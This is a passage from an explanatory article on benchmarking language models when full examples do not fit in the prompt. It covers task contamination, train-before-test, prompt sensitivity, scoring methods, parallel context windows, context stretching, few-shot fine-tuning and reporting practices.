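These gains are good evidence that the first scores were too low, but the models had an unfair advantage over the doctors. The four labelled cases showed each model which diagnoses could occur. Hager and colleagues did not tell the doctors that there were only four possible diagnoses, and they mixed in patients with other conditions so that the doctors would not notice. A model that has learned to choose among four conditions may do much worse in an emergency department, where patients can have many others. Training reduced MedGemma's lead over the other Gemma model only slightly,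 from 47.5 points to 43.7, so the unfamiliar format had lowered both scores by similar amounts.

### When a zero-shot test isn't the model's first encounter

Familiarity can also make a zero-shot score look more impressive than it is. If a model's training data contained solved examples of a task, the model has seen examples even though the prompt includes none. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) distinguishes this from the better-known problem of test questions appearing in the training data.

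"Task Contamination: Language Models May Not Be Few-Shot Anymore" compares 12 models on 16 classification datasets, some published before each model's training data was collected and some after. The baseline was a rule that always gives the most common label. Models were significantly more likely to beat this baseline on the older datasets, both zero-shot and few-shot. They rarely beat it by a significant margin when their training data could not have contained examples of the task.

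Li and Flanigan found no relation between a dataset's age and the accuracy of models fine-tuned on it, which suggests that newer datasets are not harder. Between two early versions of GPT-3, they found that scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised both. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that dates are indirect evidence, because other things also change over time.

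More direct evidence comes from a search of the small fine-tuning datasets of two models derived from LLaMA. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of RTE, a task about whether one statement follows from another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on it. Alpaca's data contained eight examples of judging film reviews, and Alpaca scored 14.6% higher on that task. These figures fit the theory, but Alpaca also gained 24.2% on a dataset for which the search found no examples. The search could have missed some, or instruction tuning could have helped in other ways.

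Removing copied test questions from the training data does not correct for familiarity with a test's format. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can catch reused or paraphrased problems, but a model whose training data passes it can still have had extensive practice with other problems of the same kind.

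If a model has practised a task, its zero-shot score fairly measures how well it does that task now, and the argument that a zero-shot score is a lower bound on capability still applies. But the score is a poor guide to how the model would handle a new task from an instruction alone, which is what many readers take "zero-shot" to mean. When two models are compared, practice can raise one model's score while lack of practice lowers the other's.

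### What a model can do now and what it could learn

The main objection to train-before-test is that it changes the model it measures. A fine-tuned model's score shows what the released model could learn, but someone who plans to use the released model without training it needs to know how well it already works. If it handles the format badly, the user will have to deal with the failures even if training could have prevented them.

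Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They say their method measures a model's potential and should be reported alongside ordinary test scores, which remain useful for judging whether a model is ready for use. They argue that potential matters more when a developer is choosing a model to adapt. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues similarly point out that people rarely use base models without adapting them first.

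Zhang and colleagues argue that picking a benchmark close to one's own application is not enough, because even benchmarks for the same skill rank models differently without equal training, and no benchmark matches an application exactly.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also defend the method on practical grounds, by comparing it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organisers let everyone train that way instead of banning it. Evaluators cannot reliably detect or prevent training on a test's tasks, so giving every model the same preparation is more realistic than banning it. The analogy supports equal preparation as a fair rule for a contest, but because altitude training makes runners fitter, it does not show that the preparation leaves the underlying ability unchanged.

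The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the training could have taught. It is fairly weak for MMLU, because the gap between older and newer models also nearly disappeared when the evaluators changed the layout without training the models. It is stronger for GSM8K, where no such check exists and training on 600,000 maths problems could teach a model a substantial amount of maths. Wang and Heckel's single labelled example can hardly teach a subject, but their second stage gives a model hundreds of rounds of practice on the test questions.

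All three studies of equal training used open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Train-before-test requires fine-tuning every model in a comparison, and some companies do not easily allow this for their commercial models. Zhang and colleagues see this as a problem with the companies rather than the method, but for now outsiders cannot use it to compare those models.

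## How can the bias be reduced when examples do not fit?

An evaluator who has no room for examples can change the prompt, the scoring, how the model processes the prompt, or the model's weights. Changes to the prompt and the scoring need few resources and work with most models. Changing the model's processing or weights usually requires access to its internals, and the resulting score is for a modified model rather than the released one.

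### Shorter examples

The evaluator can often keep only the part of an example that shows the answer's form. HELMET's placeholder demonstrations did this, and they greatly improved the scores of some instruction-tuned models but not those of base models.

An evaluator can also draw the examples from the test document, much as Yandex asked several questions about one long dialogue. Hao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Structured Prompting*, point out that GPT-3's evaluators did this in reading tests, using other questions about the same passage as demonstrations. In the earlier case of a 6,000-token document in a window of 8,192 tokens, the 1,842 tokens left over are far too few for a second document, but they can hold seven more questions with answers, at about 250 tokens each.

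Someone has to write and answer these extra questions for every test document, and the answers may reveal facts that help with the test question. The score then measures how well a model answers another question about a text the prompt has already partly explained. Hao and colleagues used different passages in their own tests and considered this stricter.

### Several wordings instead of one

Without examples, a model has only the prompt's wording and layout to go by, so one unlucky choice of either can distort its score. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of layout alone in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules for generating equivalent layouts that differed only in capitalization, spacing, separators and option numbering, so one might begin with "Passage:" and another with "PASSAGE -". They then tried ten random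 layouts on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the largest gap, for Llama 2 13B, was 76. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one layout, a different layout reversed their ranking by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. All these prompts contained one or five examples, so the results show that examples do not remove the problem, but not how large it is without them.

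The wording of the prompt also affects zero-shot scores. In their 2022 comparison of model designs, Wang and colleagues used two sets of zero-shot prompts for the same tasks. GPT-3's developers had tuned one set to get high scores from GPT-3, while volunteers had written the other for human readers. On each task, the tuned prompt beat the average volunteer prompt for every model and usually did about as well as the best volunteer prompt. The difference was largest for base models of GPT-3's type. Most of the tuned prompts made the task look like ordinary text instead of explaining it, and base models have learned to continue ordinary text.

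More recent models are less sensitive to rewording, but not to every kind of change. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points each model lost zero-shot from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
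|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Evaluators do not normally put typos in their prompts, so the last column is the best guide to how much wording matters. It made little difference for most of the models. Extra quotation marks or line breaks, which an evaluator might well include, hurt the smaller Llama model's performance far more.

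A single change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, though some of these were only swaps between two nearly equal models. Rankings were more stable when the prompt contained examples. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also reports that paraphrasing MMLU's questions lowered the scores of 28 of 34 models but left their order largely the same.

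Changes to the prompt hardly affect some strong models. In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, every model scored about the same on the original template wording as on natural rewrites. The share of problems that GPT-5.5 solved in both wordings was only 0.76% below its accuracy on the originals, while somewhat weaker models were less consistent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found no significant difference between three prompts for any of eight models on 1,037 law school admission questions. But the leading models scored 97% to 99%, which left little room for a prompt to help.

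Small models' accuracy can still vary widely with the prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on sorting news articles and judging film reviews. Putting the instruction before the text instead of next to the request for an answer lowered accuracy in all ten combinations of model and task, by 6 to 47 points. Llama 3.2 3B dropped from 74.7% to 27.6% on the news articles. One of the three prompts that kept the instruction close to the request also contained three examples, so the instruction's position was not the only difference. The same change had no consistent effect on two reasoning tests with longer questions.

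Testing several wordings multiplies the number of tokens the model must process, which matters most for long documents. If 300 questions each come with 100,000 tokens of text, one wording uses 30 million tokens and ten use 300 million. Sclar and colleagues reduce the computation by trying each layout on small batches of questions. They use half of the evaluations to look for the best layout and half to look for the worst. In each search, they test the more promising layouts on more questions. With GPT-3.5, a search through 320 layouts cost less than $10 per task on average, although those prompts were short.

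The average score over several wordings estimates what a user would get from a reasonable prompt chosen without testing. The score with the best wording is a closer estimate of the model's capability, provided the evaluator did not use the test questions to choose that wording.

### Scoring that depends less on form

In multiple-choice tests of base models, the evaluator can compare the probabilities of the answer texts instead of the letters. This avoids the problem that kept GPT-NeoX-20B from doing better than guessing when it had to answer by letter, but it makes the score depend on how each option is phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) proposes ParaEval, in which another model paraphrases every option and each option gets the score of its most probable version. In the earlier example, where "notebook" beat "computer", counting "PC" as a version of "computer" would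 make the right option win.

The wrong options need paraphrases as well. Suppose a model's scores are random. If the right option has five versions and each of three wrong options has one, the right option gets the highest of the eight scores 62.5% of the time, compared with 25% for fair guessing. Real scores are not random, so the effect is smaller in practice. When the researchers paraphrased only the right answer, scores rose by 5 to 9 points. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. A long document adds little computation if the evaluator stores the model's computations for it and reuses them for each paraphrase.

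A correction for prior preferences deals with models that favour one answer whatever the question. The evaluator first runs the prompt with the question left blank, then divides the probabilities for the real question by those for the blank one:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank question | 55% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Real question | 45% | 12% | 33% | 10% |
| Ratio | 0.82 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.67 |

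The uncorrected choice is A and the corrected choice is C. This kind of correction helped GPT-3 on three datasets and takes little computation, but it can reduce accuracy if one answer really is more common. About three-quarters of Ganesh and colleagues' airline queries belonged to one category, so a bias toward that category was useful. A model's bias may also differ between a blank prompt and one that contains a long document.

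If the model writes out its reasoning, the evaluator can let it finish and then restrict the final answer to valid options. Karmakar and Chatterjee discovered how much this can matter through a mistake of their own. They had asked their five models to reason step by step on ARC-Challenge, but their program accepted an answer only if the reply or its last line began with the right letter. They then scored the same replies in two other ways:

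| How the program found the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right letter at the start of the reply or last line | 14.2% |
| Search for phrases such as "the correct answer is" | 75.5% |
| Model adds one letter, restricted to A, B, C or D | 80.8% |

With prompts that did not ask for reasoning, the average was 79.6%. Restricting the last letter helped Qwen 2.5 7B most, because its replies sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the 256-token limit. The search found a correct answer in 71.0% of its replies, and the restricted letter was correct in 89.6%.

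The extra step adds one short run per question. But a restricted answer is always valid, even when the model has reached no conclusion, so the score again includes lucky guesses. Restriction also fixes only the answer's format, and it barely changed most models' zero-shot scores in the Japanese clinical test.

A grader that judges content can accept a correct answer in any wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompts per benchmark to see whether the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from the models or the scoring. When they scored Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge by comparing the probabilities of the options, its results ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded Gemma's written answers by meaning, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

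Rankings also became more stable. Among the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Part of the improvement may come from letting the models write their answers, since the comparison changed the answer format as well as the grading. On the MATH dataset, grading with a carefully written program that recognised equivalent formulas was about as stable as grading with a model, so a second model isn't always necessary.

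Human annotators checked 600 answers from each benchmark, one for each of 50 questions under each of 12 prompts. For 73% of the questions, either all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong. On GPQA the figure was 52%, so the prompt still affected whether the model answered many of the hardest questions correctly.

As in HELMET, the grader does not have to read the long document, which keeps the cost low. The score then measures whether the answer is right, not whether the model followed the formatting instructions. An evaluator who cares about both can report a separate score for each.

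### Splitting examples across parallel windows

With an open model, an evaluator can change which parts of the prompt the model reads together. Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, split the examples among several copies of the window, without further training. The examples in each copy must leave room for the test question and its answer.

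1. Divide the examples into B groups, each no longer than N − T tokens.
2. Number the token positions in every group from 1, so that the model never meets a position number that it did not meet in training.
3. Let each token in a group attend to (draw information from) only the earlier tokens in the same group.
4. Give the test question the last T position numbers, and let it attend to all the groups.

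B groups of examples can take up B × (N − T) tokens in total, where N is the length of the context window and T is the length of the test question. With a 2,048-token window and a 248-token test question, three groups can hold 5,400 tokens of examples, compared with 1,800 for one group. The model processes the test question as if each group came immediately before it.

Ratner and colleagues compared three groups of examples with an ordinary prompt full of examples. On tasks with more than five categories, the three groups raised accuracy by 6.7 to 7.9 points on average, depending on the model. The largest model, Jurassic-1 with 178 billion parameters, improved from 65.7% to 79.9% on Clinic-150. On tasks with five categories or fewer, the gains were small or uncertain.

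The method does not help much when a single example is too long. Each group still has only N − T tokens, which for the 6,000-token document leaves 1,842 tokens for a 6,250-token example, however many groups there are. The method is useful for somewhat shorter texts. If the instruction, test input and answer take 3,200 tokens of an 8,192-token window and each example takes 3,100, an ordinary prompt has room for one example and three parallel windows have room for three.

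An evaluator could also make room for a complete example by putting it and the test document in separate windows, with only the question after them. But the model would process the document without seeing the example, so the example could influence only how the model reads the question and writes the answer.

Ratner and colleagues' test on HotpotQA shows that this separation can lower accuracy on some questions. Each question came with ten documents, which nearly filled the window, so the test was zero-shot. They put two documents in each of five windows. Their 17-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.7% on questions that compare two things, such as which of two basketball players had played for more teams. It fell from 27.1% to 24.0% on questions where one document identifies a person and another gives a fact about that person. The model could not use the first document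 while it was reading the second. *APE* (2025) reports that plain parallel reading also hurt a Llama 2 chat model, especially on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, and proposes a correction that needs no training.

Structured prompting, which Hao and colleagues developed at about the same time, also reads groups of examples separately. It places each group so that it ends right before the test question, and it keeps the question's share of the model's attention from shrinking as groups are added. Attention divides a fixed total among all the tokens. If the question and each of ten groups had equal weight, the question would get only 1/11 of the total, or about 9%. Structured prompting multiplies the question's weight by the number of groups, which raises its share to 10/20, or 50%, the same as with a single group.

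On TREC, where the model sorts questions into six types, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 44.6% zero-shot, 81.4% with the 116 examples that fit into one context window, and 85.1% with 1,000 examples. Most of the gain therefore came from the first 116 examples. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses from fixed options, the same model scored 70.9% zero-shot and 72.1% with 200 examples.

### Stretching the window

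Another way to make room for examples is to extend the context window. Many current models encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal representation, a scheme called RoPE. A model trained on sequences of up to 8,000 tokens was not trained on the rotations for later positions. Rescaling reduces the rotations so that later positions fall within the trained range. With a factor of four, position 32,000 gets the rotation that position 8,000 had in training. YaRN, a widely used refinement, reduces the slow rotations most and leaves the fast ones, which distinguish neighbouring tokens, largely unchanged.

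Rescaling alone may not be enough. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) tested YaRN at up to twice the original length, without further training on long texts. The model predicted text as well as before, but it did no better at finding a planted fact than a model whose input had been cut to the original length. If an evaluator stretched a window this way to fit in an example, the model might fail to use part of the prompt.

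Training on long texts helps but takes a lot of computation. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Stacked from One* that reaching 128,000 tokens with YaRN requires training on sequences of 64,000. In their own method, the model's lower layers compress the earlier text in chunks, up to eightfold, and the full model reads the compressed version. They trained it on sequences of 8,192 tokens, and it still predicted text well at 128,000, although they had only ten test texts of that length. Given the YaRN result, good prediction is weak evidence, but the method also matched or beat comparable ones on tests of long-document understanding.

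Stretching the context window can also make a model worse at short texts. According to *LinearARD* (2026), rescaling shifts the model's attention away from the patterns it learned in training. The paper proposes correcting this by training the stretched model to imitate the original on texts that fit the original window. *AdaRoPE* (2026) adjusts the rescaling separately for each attention head. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this recovered part of the lost performance on short texts and improved results on long ones.

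Stretching a model's context window can therefore add another reason for its score to be too low. To check, the evaluator can run the original and stretched models on the same short questions, and test whether the stretched model finds a fact placed beyond the original limit.

### Training on a few examples

An evaluator can use examples to adjust the model instead of putting them in the prompt. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) presented a recipe for this called T-Few. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds small sets of multipliers that strengthen or weaken signals inside each layer. All the multipliers started at 1, so the model initially behaved exactly as before. The team trained them on a mixture of other tasks and then on 20 to 70 examples of the task to be tested.

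The training raised the probability of the right answer and lowered that of the wrong ones. It also divided each option's log-probability by its length before comparing the options, as the test did. On nine datasets, the 11-billion-parameter model T0 scored 66.9% zero-shot and 72.4% after training. GPT-3, which is 16 times as large, scored 66.6% with examples in its prompt. T0 did worse with examples in its prompt than without them, so training was the only one of these methods that let it benefit from examples.

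Training with T-Few for one dataset took about half an hour on a single graphics processor and cost about $2. It used 8,000 sequences (1,000 steps of eight), each about 103 tokens long in these tests. With 6,250-token examples, it would process about 60 times as many tokens, which would take more than a day on the same processor and cost considerably more. But each example has to fit into the window only by itself, not beside a test question, so training is the most direct remedy when complete examples are too long for the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested only classification and multiple-choice tasks, so their result doesn't show how much training would help with written answers about long documents.

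Some later methods combine training with examples in the prompt, so they again need room for examples in the context window. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) trains a model on prompts that each contain several examples. *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (2025) compares test-time training, which adjusts the model's weights on different orderings of the examples, with context tuning, which keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the stored representation that the model computed from the examples. These methods are useful when examples fit but don't help enough on their own. If even one example doesn't fit beside the test question, T-Few's approach of training on one example at a time is more practical.

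The score after training measures what the model can do once it has learned from a certain number of examples. Like train-before-test, it doesn't measure how well the released model would follow an instruction it has never seen, so the evaluator should report the zero-shot score as well.

### What to report

No remedy removes the bias completely, so readers need enough detail to judge how much may remain. A report should state:

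- the size of the context window, and how much of it the evaluator reserved for the answer
- the number of demonstrations, and whether they were complete or shortened
- the exact prompt, and the rule or grader that decided which answers were correct
- the share of inputs that the evaluator had to cut
- the share of answers that the scoring program could not read
- the average and range of scores across several wordings
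- the other elicitation methods tried, with their results

Karmakar and Chatterjee also recommend keeping the full text of every answer, which allowed them to rescore their own. Unreadable answers should be counted separately from refusals and technical errors. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) counts them separately for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and states the token limit for answers and whether that limit includes the model's reasoning.

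A statement of an invented result might look like this:

> The model correctly answered an average of 61% of 300 questions about 60 company reports across five wordings. The scores ranged from 57% to 64%, and the lower 95% confidence limit for the average is 55%. The window holds 32,768 tokens, and we reserved 1,024 for the answer. The average input had 24,000 tokens, so no complete example fitted. We used two short examples with the reports left out. Without these examples, the average was 54%. We had to cut 15 of the 300 inputs (5%). A second model graded the answers by content. Of the 1,500 answers, 45 (3%) were unreadable because they reached the token limit, and 10 were refusals. We counted all of these as wrong. We did not try fine-tuning. The prompts, the grading instructions and all the answers are in the appendix.

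These details let a reader estimate how much each problem could have lowered the score. Even if every unreadable answer and refusal had been correct, the score would have risen by less than 4 points. Truncating the inputs lowered it by at most another 5. Neither problem can explain the remaining wrong answers, which account for about 30 points. Some of them may reflect a lack of ability, and others a misunderstanding that a complete example or fine-tuning would have cleared up.
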